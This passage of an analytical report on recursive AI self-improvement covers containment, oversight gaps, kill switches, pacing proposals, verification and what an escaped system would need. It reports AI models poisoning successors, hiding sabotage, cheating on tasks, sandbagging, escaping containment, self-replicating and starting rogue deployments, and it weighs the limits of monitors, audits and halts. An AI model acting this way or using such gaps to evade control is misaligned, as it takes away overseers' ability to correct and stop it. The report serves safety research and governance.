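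Research doesn't require all of this access at once. A company could give its agents copies of the code, a stored library of papers and data, and a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to run on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. OpenAI's offline training shows that at least part of frontier development can work this way.

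Isolating a whole research site protects the outside world, but it doesn't protect the AI's successor, which is inside the site with the AI. The AI could still alter the successor's code or training data.

### Flaws that pass to successors

An AI that does research can affect the next model through the data it prepares, the code it writes and the tests it runs. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Accidents could do similar damage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain the model, and may never be detected.

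Anthropic raises the possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Whether this happens depends on how much misalignment the checks remove in each generation. In a made-up example, a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000, and the rate doubles with each generation if nobody intervenes. After ten generations without intervention, the rate reaches about one task in ten. If checks remove 60% of the problem each time, the rate instead falls by a fifth per generation, reaching about one task in 93,000 after ten generations.

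So inheritance alone doesn't make the loop dangerous. Developers can also compare each new model with an older one they trust, and retrain the new one if they find a problem. Anthropic describes a hopeful case in which well-aligned models discover safety methods that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development if they can't find any.

The argument is stronger when AI also builds the safeguards. Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the review is useful, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them. Claude may also be worse at finding the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to find, because its author would be trying to hide it.

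### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in AI-written work. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between what a company needs and what it achieves:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and tools a company has available for oversight. A company may not use all of it, because checking takes time and money. Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap.

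| What automation affects | How it could narrow the gap | How it could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Researchers spend less time on routine work and more on checking | The company employs fewer researchers |
| Understanding | AI leaves logs and written reasoning that people can inspect | People lose hands-on knowledge, and results become harder to follow |
| Monitoring | Automatic tools watch AI agents continuously, which people would not accept for themselves | Staff hand out tasks and stop supervising |
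| Errors | Better AI makes fewer mistakes than people | AI makes more mistakes, or cheats on its tasks |
| Decisions | Automatic tools help to check them | There are more of them, each has larger effects, and fewer people make them |

The need for oversight can rise even if AI is as careful as people are. With eight times as much code to review as in 2024, Anthropic's engineers could read only a quarter of it as carefully as before, even if they doubled their total review time.

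Automation helps most with monitoring. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person working full-time would have needed about 77 years to review those at a minute each. The search found no other cases as serious as the four already known. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of those four.

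This kind of search depends on what the records show. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

### Do people still understand the work?

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Here, "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

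Bodkin and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. In their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. Cleaner code could partly explain the drop in comments, but they also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

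One reply is that people have always relied on tools they don't fully understand. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare AI with high-level programming languages, which let developers write complex software without working in a processor's basic instructions. The comparison is a fair argument that people don't need to read every line of code. But the programs that translate those languages follow fixed rules and rarely make mistakes, while AI agents misunderstand instructions and sometimes cheat, so their users need to know more about what they produce.

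Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to test whether AI developers understand their own work. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training method, and study it. They then question the people responsible, who can't use AI during the meeting. The audit is much like a thesis defence, except that the knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone understands each key part.

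The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and how they did the work, and must know the findings well. The auditors expect only limited knowledge of the model's internals, because nobody in the industry can fully explain those. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and the company must reverse affected releases. Teams can appeal.

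Because auditors would check only a sample, audits are better at revealing a general decline in understanding than at catching one act of sabotage. If a fifth of a laboratory's work was not properly understood by anyone, 20 random audits would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one example. But if auditors checked 5% of all contributions, they would have a 95% chance of missing a single dangerous one.

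A team could also explain a training method perfectly and still miss the misaligned aims it produces, because the audits are least strict about the part of the model where those aims lie. People don't learn faster just because AI works faster, so the audits would slow the most automated laboratories most, which some would consider an advantage.

### Stopping the loop

The best reply to this argument is that recursive self-improvement depends on hardware. Millions of automated researchers and their experiments need large data centres, and whoever controls those can stop the research by halting the jobs or cutting the power. The buildings are hard to hide, but it is easy to hide what runs inside them, and Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. This is a bigger problem for outside governments than for the company running the research. Chan and colleagues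 suggest that governments work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs.

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause training. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

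The September response was slow, however. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot called this a failure of the kill switch in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI now has a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system goes down, frontier models in research also stop producing output. Monitoring can also halt a job automatically when a model reaches the internet.

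This is a big improvement, but the 35 seconds start with the order to halt, so they don't include the time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Large groups of agents can also do a lot of work in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and a group of that size does about 97 hours of combined work in that time. A halt also can't recall information that has already left.

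A company gives up more progress by pausing as the self-improvement loop speeds up. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a company that stops all progress for 11 days gives up a gain of about 6%. At ten times that pace, it gives up about 75%. A company that willingly pauses today might therefore hesitate when a pause matters more, unless its competitors agree to stop as well.

### Better tests and gradual release

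AI can make containers harder to design, but it can also help strengthen them. OpenAI has teams of its most capable models continually try to reach the internet and break through the barriers around its research systems. The tests therefore get harder as the models improve, which avoids the problem of testing a container only against older models. However, a misaligned model might not report a flaw it could use later. Testers can plant flaws and count how many the model reports, but a capable model may realise it is being tested.

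OpenAI combines four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If each layer missed 10% of dangerous actions and their failures were independent, one in 10,000 would get past all four. If a more capable model raised each layer's miss rate to 30%, 81 in 10,000 would get through. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a skill that helps a model evade one layer may also help it evade others. Several layers are still much better than one, but developers can't assume that total protection will decline gradually as models improve.

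Companies can also release improved models in stages. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to the public. This lets the company observe how a model behaves with its own staff before millions of people use it. For self-improvement, the most important decision comes earlier, when a model first helps with research, so rules that apply only to public release don't cover it.

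OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that safety checks should come earlier, with companies required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

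### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

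METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions.

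Limited capability is the only protection that successful self-improvement is certain to weaken. Anthropic's case relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. As long as that is true, a record without serious misbehaviour is good evidence that a model is safe. If a later model could hide what it was doing, the same record would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic would then need safeguards that work against a model trying to evade them. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which leaves less time to build those safeguards.

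## Slowing or halting the development process

A container limits what one system can do, so a developer whose AI keeps producing better systems has to keep rebuilding the container. Developers could also restrict the process that produces the systems by limiting how quickly new models arrive, how much of the research AI does, and how much hardware it has. This would give people more time to test containers and study models. It would not restrict a model that is already running, so developers would still need containment.

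### What governments could limit

| Option | What it acts on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to governments | What officials know about automated research | It slows nothing by itself |
| Limits on capability gains per period | How far models can advance before the next review | Capability is hard to measure |
| Isolated sites for automated research | What research systems can reach, and what can leave the site | Research inside can still go at full speed |
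| Powers to pause particular workloads | Individual research jobs in a data centre | Officials have to know which jobs are research |
| A verified pause | Frontier development at every leading developer | Each developer has to confirm that the others have stopped |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider the first four, and Anthropic wants the world to have the option of the fifth. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how a company decides to use its models more widely internally, and any incidents. Governments could also require outside evaluators to test models before a company uses them internally, or to work inside the company permanently, as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

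A limit on capability gains might cap how many points a company's best model could rise each year on an index such as Epoch AI's. Companies now have reasons to make their models score well on such tests, but a cap would give them an incentive to hide what their models can do, so the tests would need to detect deliberate underperformance.

All these powers could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. They also want governments to prepare the rules in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

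### Waiting before a new model joins the research

One way to slow development is to delay using a new model to help build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and would let a regulator extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

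In Burtsev's model, a waiting period lengthens the generation time but leaves the reproduction number, R_AI, unchanged. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8% and a 90-day wait adds about half. If the loop speeds up to one generation a month, a 14-day wait adds almost half and a 90-day wait makes each generation four times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. But these figures overstate the delay, because the company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

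In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate the actual delays.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

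These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

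The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that the dangerous phase lasts six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, very little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. The 14 days are still useful as an experiment, because Anthropic will learn whether it can keep a new model out of its own research.

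### Why one company's restraint may not be enough

If only one company slows down, its competitors' work may keep the self-improvement loop going. In Burtsev's model, two laboratories that share improvements can sustain acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

Suppose laboratories A and B each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work. Each also gets 0.3 from the other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. A then makes a lucky advance worth 10 units of progress. One generation later, it leads to 8 units at A and 3 at B, and a generation after that, to 7.3 at A and 4.8 at B. The total grows from 10 to 11 to 12.1, or 10% per generation. Without B, the effect at A would have shrunk from 10 to 8 to 6.4.

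If A stops all its research, B is left with 0.8 and the acceleration can't sustain itself. Partial restraint may achieve much less. If B changes nothing, A would have to cut its own figure from 0.8 to below 0.55 to bring the pair under the threshold. With more laboratories, even a complete stop by one may not be enough. If five laboratories each have 0.8 from their own work and 0.075 from each of the others, each has a total of 1.1. After one leaves, the other four still have 1.025 each, which is above the threshold.

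Burtsev also simulated different ways of organising the industry. AI took 2.8 years to go from general intelligence to superintelligence when laboratories shared improvements freely, and 6.1 years when they worked mostly in secret, even though the sharing laboratories put in 20% less research effort. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how strongly one laboratory's progress helps another. The simulation suggests that secrecy could weaken a self-improvement loop shared between laboratories, but secrecy would also keep safety methods from spreading and make the laboratories harder to monitor.

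The more familiar objection is that a company that pauses lets less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic argued in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. The network model only partly supports this objection. Competitors can sustain the loop without the leader, but they may also slow down because they can no longer learn from it.

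### Who would slow down, and on what terms

Anthropic said in June that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This commits the company to very little for now, because the means of verification don't exist.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out a plan for the slowdown he called for on 12 September. It starts with outside evaluators in every frontier company, followed by common limits for companies in democracies and then agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the problems of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

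The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, quickly said they agreed with the essay calling for a slowdown. Three months earlier, a sceptic quoted in Scientific American had said Musk would never slow down. Their agreement doesn't show that they slowed down, and METR later found that Anthropic itself had roughly doubled its pace over the past year.

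In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Daniel Eth, a co-author of Chan's paper, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Mowshowitz quotes his comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If a year or two of extra work is enough, the United States might be able to use part of its lead to do it. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer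 than that lead, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough.

In a statement issued in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed as a red line that no AI system should copy or improve itself, or build others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help. This rule would forbid an AI system from building its successor entirely on its own, but would allow most of what companies do in 2026, since people still approve the work. It would also allow such work at a laboratory where approval had become a formality. The scientists signed as individuals, so the statement binds no government.

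The US government has mostly let companies set the pace of AI development. In September, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. At the end of that month, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't slow development.

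### What verification would have to detect

A frontier training run uses a huge number of chips for weeks or months, and those chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Inspectors who know how many chips a company has can work out the largest run it could do. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* points out that as long as progress depends on more compute, a laboratory can also easily rule out that a competitor is advancing extremely fast, which makes cutting corners less tempting.

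That reassurance disappears if software drives the progress. A better training method may be a few pages of code, which a company can test in small experiments and copy in seconds. AI agents that do research also run on the same kinds of chips as models that serve customers, so the two look much alike from outside the building.

Better software also weakens any fixed limit on training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes the whole permitted amount to train today will take a ninth of it in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research on algorithms as well.

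To verify a real pause, inspectors would therefore have to detect:

- large training runs, including those at undeclared sites
- smaller experiments that could lead to better methods
- AI agents doing research on chips that a company says are serving customers
- new methods or model weights leaving for a site outside the agreement.

Anthropic distinguishes between detecting a violation and verifying that everyone has complied, which is harder. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technologies, but notes that building the trust and equipment for such agreements took decades. The parties to an AI pause would also have to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

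Evaluators inside companies could solve part of the problem. They can read the records of individual jobs and ask staff what the jobs are for, which gives them information that power meters can't provide. Amodei considers them the key to making any commitment verifiable, and Chan and Huamani report that Altman supports the idea. But evaluators can't inspect a site they don't know about. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings also show how hard it is to convince competitors without revealing trade secrets. If the United States and China adopted the same arrangement, each would have to let the other's inspectors see some of its most valuable technology.

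Some rules would also be easier to check than others. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, so someone would have to judge whether the safety is adequate. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check a cap with less judgement, but they would still have to separate research from other work. A complete stop would be simpler to check, since any research job they found would be a violation.

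### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries that can't verify each other's restraint might rely on threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state making a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through covert cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects such sabotage, none has much to gain by racing ahead.

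1. *Rivals would rather stop such a project than tolerate it.* A large lead could bring a decisive military advantage, and a loss of control could harm everyone. But a state that is only slightly behind might prefer to steal the results or speed up its own work.
2. *Rivals can tell when to act.* They can see large data centres being built, but not what the models inside are doing.
3. *Sabotage would work.* Data centres are large and hard to protect. A state could still spread its research over many sites and keep copies of its code and weights, so an attack might only delay it.
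4. *The threat is believable.* A state that attacks a data centre risks war, and its rival may not believe that it would take that risk.

The second premise is the weakest for recursive self-improvement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely out of public view, without a single recognisable event. Burtsev's model also implies that a loop that has just passed onset looks like ordinary progress. States that wait for clear evidence may therefore act too late, but if they act on weak evidence, they will often be wrong. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has passed onset, and spies would report it 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. Only about 17% of their reports would be right.

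States could instead tie the threat to something visible, such as building a data centre above an agreed size or turning inspectors away. This makes deterrence more practical, but requires much the same monitoring as a negotiated limit. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments decide whether and how to deter a rival's automated research, and test their plans in war games. They also warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

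### What the law requires inside companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

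New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report safety incidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. A voluntary code of practice asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life.

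Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could follow California's law without disclosing how much of its research AI does or how fast its algorithms are improving. None of these laws limits the pace of that research. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants a US federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas. Under his proposal, the government could block internal training and use as well as public releases, but only through a defined administrative process.

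## What an uncontained system would need to keep improving

An uncontained system is one that runs where no responsible operator can limit or stop it. Laws and agreements can slow companies down, but they can't restrain such a system. It could do harm without improving. To keep improving, it would need most of what an AI company needs, and compute for experiments and training would usually be the hardest to get outside a company.

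### Four cases

| Case | Weights | Compute to run copies | Compute for experiments and training | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system running unsanctioned inside its developer's computers | Already there | Part of the developer's | The developer's, if the system can use or influence it | The developer pays | Until the developer notices and halts it |
| A system running on outside computers | It needs a copy of itself | A few chips or more, depending on the model | Far more than it needs to run | It has to find its own | Until someone stops every copy |
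| Stolen weights run by people | The thieves have them | Whatever the thieves control | Little for a gang, possibly a lot for a state | The thieves pay | As long as the thieves can operate |
| Openly released weights | Anyone can download them | Whatever each user has | Spread over many users, a few of them large | Users pay | Unlimited, since nobody can recall them |

A system running on its developer's computers is uncontained only until the developer notices, because the developer can then cut the power. Released weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a careful user can contain a copy. But users can easily remove a released model's safeguards, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that the developer can't patch weaknesses in a model it no longer hosts.

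Weights let someone run a model, but they don't include the data and methods used to produce it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. Anyone who wants to build a successor has to work out much of the training process again, although the model itself could help.

### Copying and improving are different abilities

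A system copies itself by putting its weights on another machine and running them there. The copy has the same capabilities as the original. To improve, the system has to find a better method, test it, train a model with it and check that the new model is better. AISI's replication tests cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a model on that compute and keeping it running, so a model that is very bad at research could still pass all of them.

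A system that copies itself adds research labour but doesn't make its software any better. It could also make some improvements with few resources by rewriting its own tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but these gains will probably run out if the underlying model stays fixed.

### How well models can copy themselves

In 2024, METR introduced "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). A year later this still looked fairly distant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) said it would require the ability to do software tasks that take a person weeks, whereas GPT-5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take 2 hours and 17 minutes. Models have since closed much of that gap. Todd estimates the comparable figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 40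 hours, a full working week.

Scores on tests of the separate skills rose over the same period. On 11 of AISI's replication tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at the early stages but weak at the later ones. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

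Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models were copying an open model's weights because they have no access to their own. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model that runs on a single chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, copies made further copies until the researchers ended the experiment after the third.

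The conditions were easy, because the researchers told the models to copy themselves and the target machines had a deliberate weakness and no defences. The success rates also leave out runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate drops from 33% to 15%. Nobody was trying to stop the copies in these tests, but their number grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before someone stops it.

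A more cautious review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026), rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, when Opus 4 was new, and Opus 4 also did badly in Palisade's test. The rating is therefore of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

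Companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer uses it as a threshold for stronger safeguards and that OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to delay a release. This change is easier to defend if a system can only copy itself. In Palisade's test, every copy had the same weights as the model before it, so copying produced no improvement.

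### A ten-thousandth of a laboratory

The workforce estimate from Chan and colleagues, about 20 million researcher-equivalents for one large developer, gives a sense of scale. With a ten-thousandth of that developer's 10^13 tokens a day, a system would have

10^9 tokens a day ÷ (5·10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2,000 researcher-equivalents

The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the range is 200 to 20,000. As before, the figure leaves out chips for experiments and assumes that expert-level models need no more compute to run than today's, though a better model might need many more tokens to do a day's work, or far fewer. The estimate also favours the outside system by assuming that it runs as efficiently on scattered or rented hardware as in a developer's data centre, and that it uses all its compute for research and none for earning money or staying in operation.

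Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The outside system could run 2,000, but they would have little computing power to work with. If the developer runs its models on a million chips, the outside system's share would be 100. Each chip might sustain 4·10^14 calculations a second in training, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8·10^24 calculations to train. GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6·10^25, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. Even with all 100 chips used for training and none for running researchers or experiments, the outside system would need about 4.6 years to train a Kimi K2.5 and 52 years to train a GPT-5.

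Even running a strong model would take up much of the hardware. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, so 100 chips would hold two copies. This is consistent with the figure of 2,000, because each copy can work on many tasks at once. Palisade's open models needed only one or two chips, but models that easy to copy are not the most likely to make a research breakthrough.

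### Which requirement binds first

To keep improving, a system on outside computers would mainly need compute for experiments and training. It would need to obtain weights only once, and running a small model takes little hardware. Money matters mostly because it pays for chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 100 chips cost about $2.6 million a year, which a system capable of expert work could plausibly earn. A single training run on the scale of Kimi K2.5 would cost about $12 million, and one on the scale of GPT-5 nearly $140 million. Chips may also be hard to get at any price. In June, Mantell and Stewart reported an Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

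If a model's weights were stolen, whether it could keep improving would depend on who stole them. A criminal group would face the same shortage of computing power. A state with its own data centres might not, and it could immediately use a frontier model for AI research. The result would be more like a new competitor with a strong head start than a runaway machine.

People can run openly released weights indefinitely, so the constraint is again compute. Most users have little compute, and the few with a lot are mainly companies that already develop AI. Their systems are uncontained only if the companies run them carelessly.

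Inside a developer's own computers, compute is plentiful and time binds instead.

### Why an outside system would fall behind

The growth equation quantifies the disadvantage. Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress is proportional to k^λ, where k reflects how many researchers the available compute can support. An outside system that starts with the same software and a ten-thousandth of the compute has a k that is 10,000 times smaller. The condition for acceleration doesn't depend on k, so a small system could in principle pass onset, but it would progress 10,000^λ times more slowly, or 100 times if λ is 0.5. If the developer doubled its software quality in a month, the outside system would need more than eight years to do the same.

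A lower λ narrows the gap. At 0.25, the outside system is only ten times slower, because a workforce of millions wastes most of its effort on duplicated work. Trammell's limits on parallel research therefore slow small systems less than large ones. But the equation leaves out experiments. If labour can't replace them, 2,000 researchers with almost nothing to test on would make slower progress than the equation implies.

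### What could remove the limit

The best argument against this reassuring picture is that compute requirements keep falling. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. After two years, the 52 years needed to train a GPT-5 on 100 chips would shrink to about six years if training efficiency triples every year, or to about 16 months if it doubles every 4.5 months.

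Efficiency gains alone wouldn't let an uncontained system catch up with the laboratories, which benefit from the same gains. But a system that reaches the 2026 frontier in 2029 might still be able to improve itself, and whether that's dangerous depends on how well defended everyone else is by then.

An uncontained system could also get a better model without doing any research, by waiting for the next open release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's measure of task length. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months in October, while AISI had found 4 to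 7 months in July, down from a previous range of 6 to 10 months.

These figures probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because the comparisons use released models and the companies have stronger ones in-house. AISI also suspects that developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on early cyber tests, although Axios reported when it came out in July that it might rival the best American systems.

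A system that switches to a newly released open-weight model isn't improving itself, since other people did the work. The new model also might not share the old one's aims, and developers could stop publishing weights. Measuring how far open models lag behind the frontier in months can also hide a growing gap. If frontier progress sped up tenfold and open developers' progress didn't, a four-month lag would soon mean something like 40 months of progress at the old pace.

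A system hidden inside an AI laboratory would get around the compute limit more directly. One per cent of the developer's token capacity would support about 200,000 researcher-equivalents, again give or take a factor of ten. The developer is already training a successor, so the system would only need to influence the result.

In early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents could start rogue deployments, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, reports that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. The motive can be as mundane as getting more compute for a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training makes models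 very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, and that more compute helps with that.

So the limit on such a system is the developer's ability to find and halt it. METR's finding applies only to the models of February and March 2026, and later models may be harder to stop.

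## Whether a contained system could counter an uncontained one

An uncontained system on outside computers would probably have far less compute than an AI company, so the company's own models might be able to help people find and stop it. But the company contains those models because it can't be sure of their aims, and containment limits how well they can defend anyone. A contained system could do a lot to find and fix weaknesses in advance, though it would be much less useful in a fight that moves faster than people can check its work.

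### Five tasks and three roles

Countering an uncontained system can involve five tasks:

- **Detection:** finding out that the system is running, and where.
- **Repair:** fixing the weaknesses it could use.
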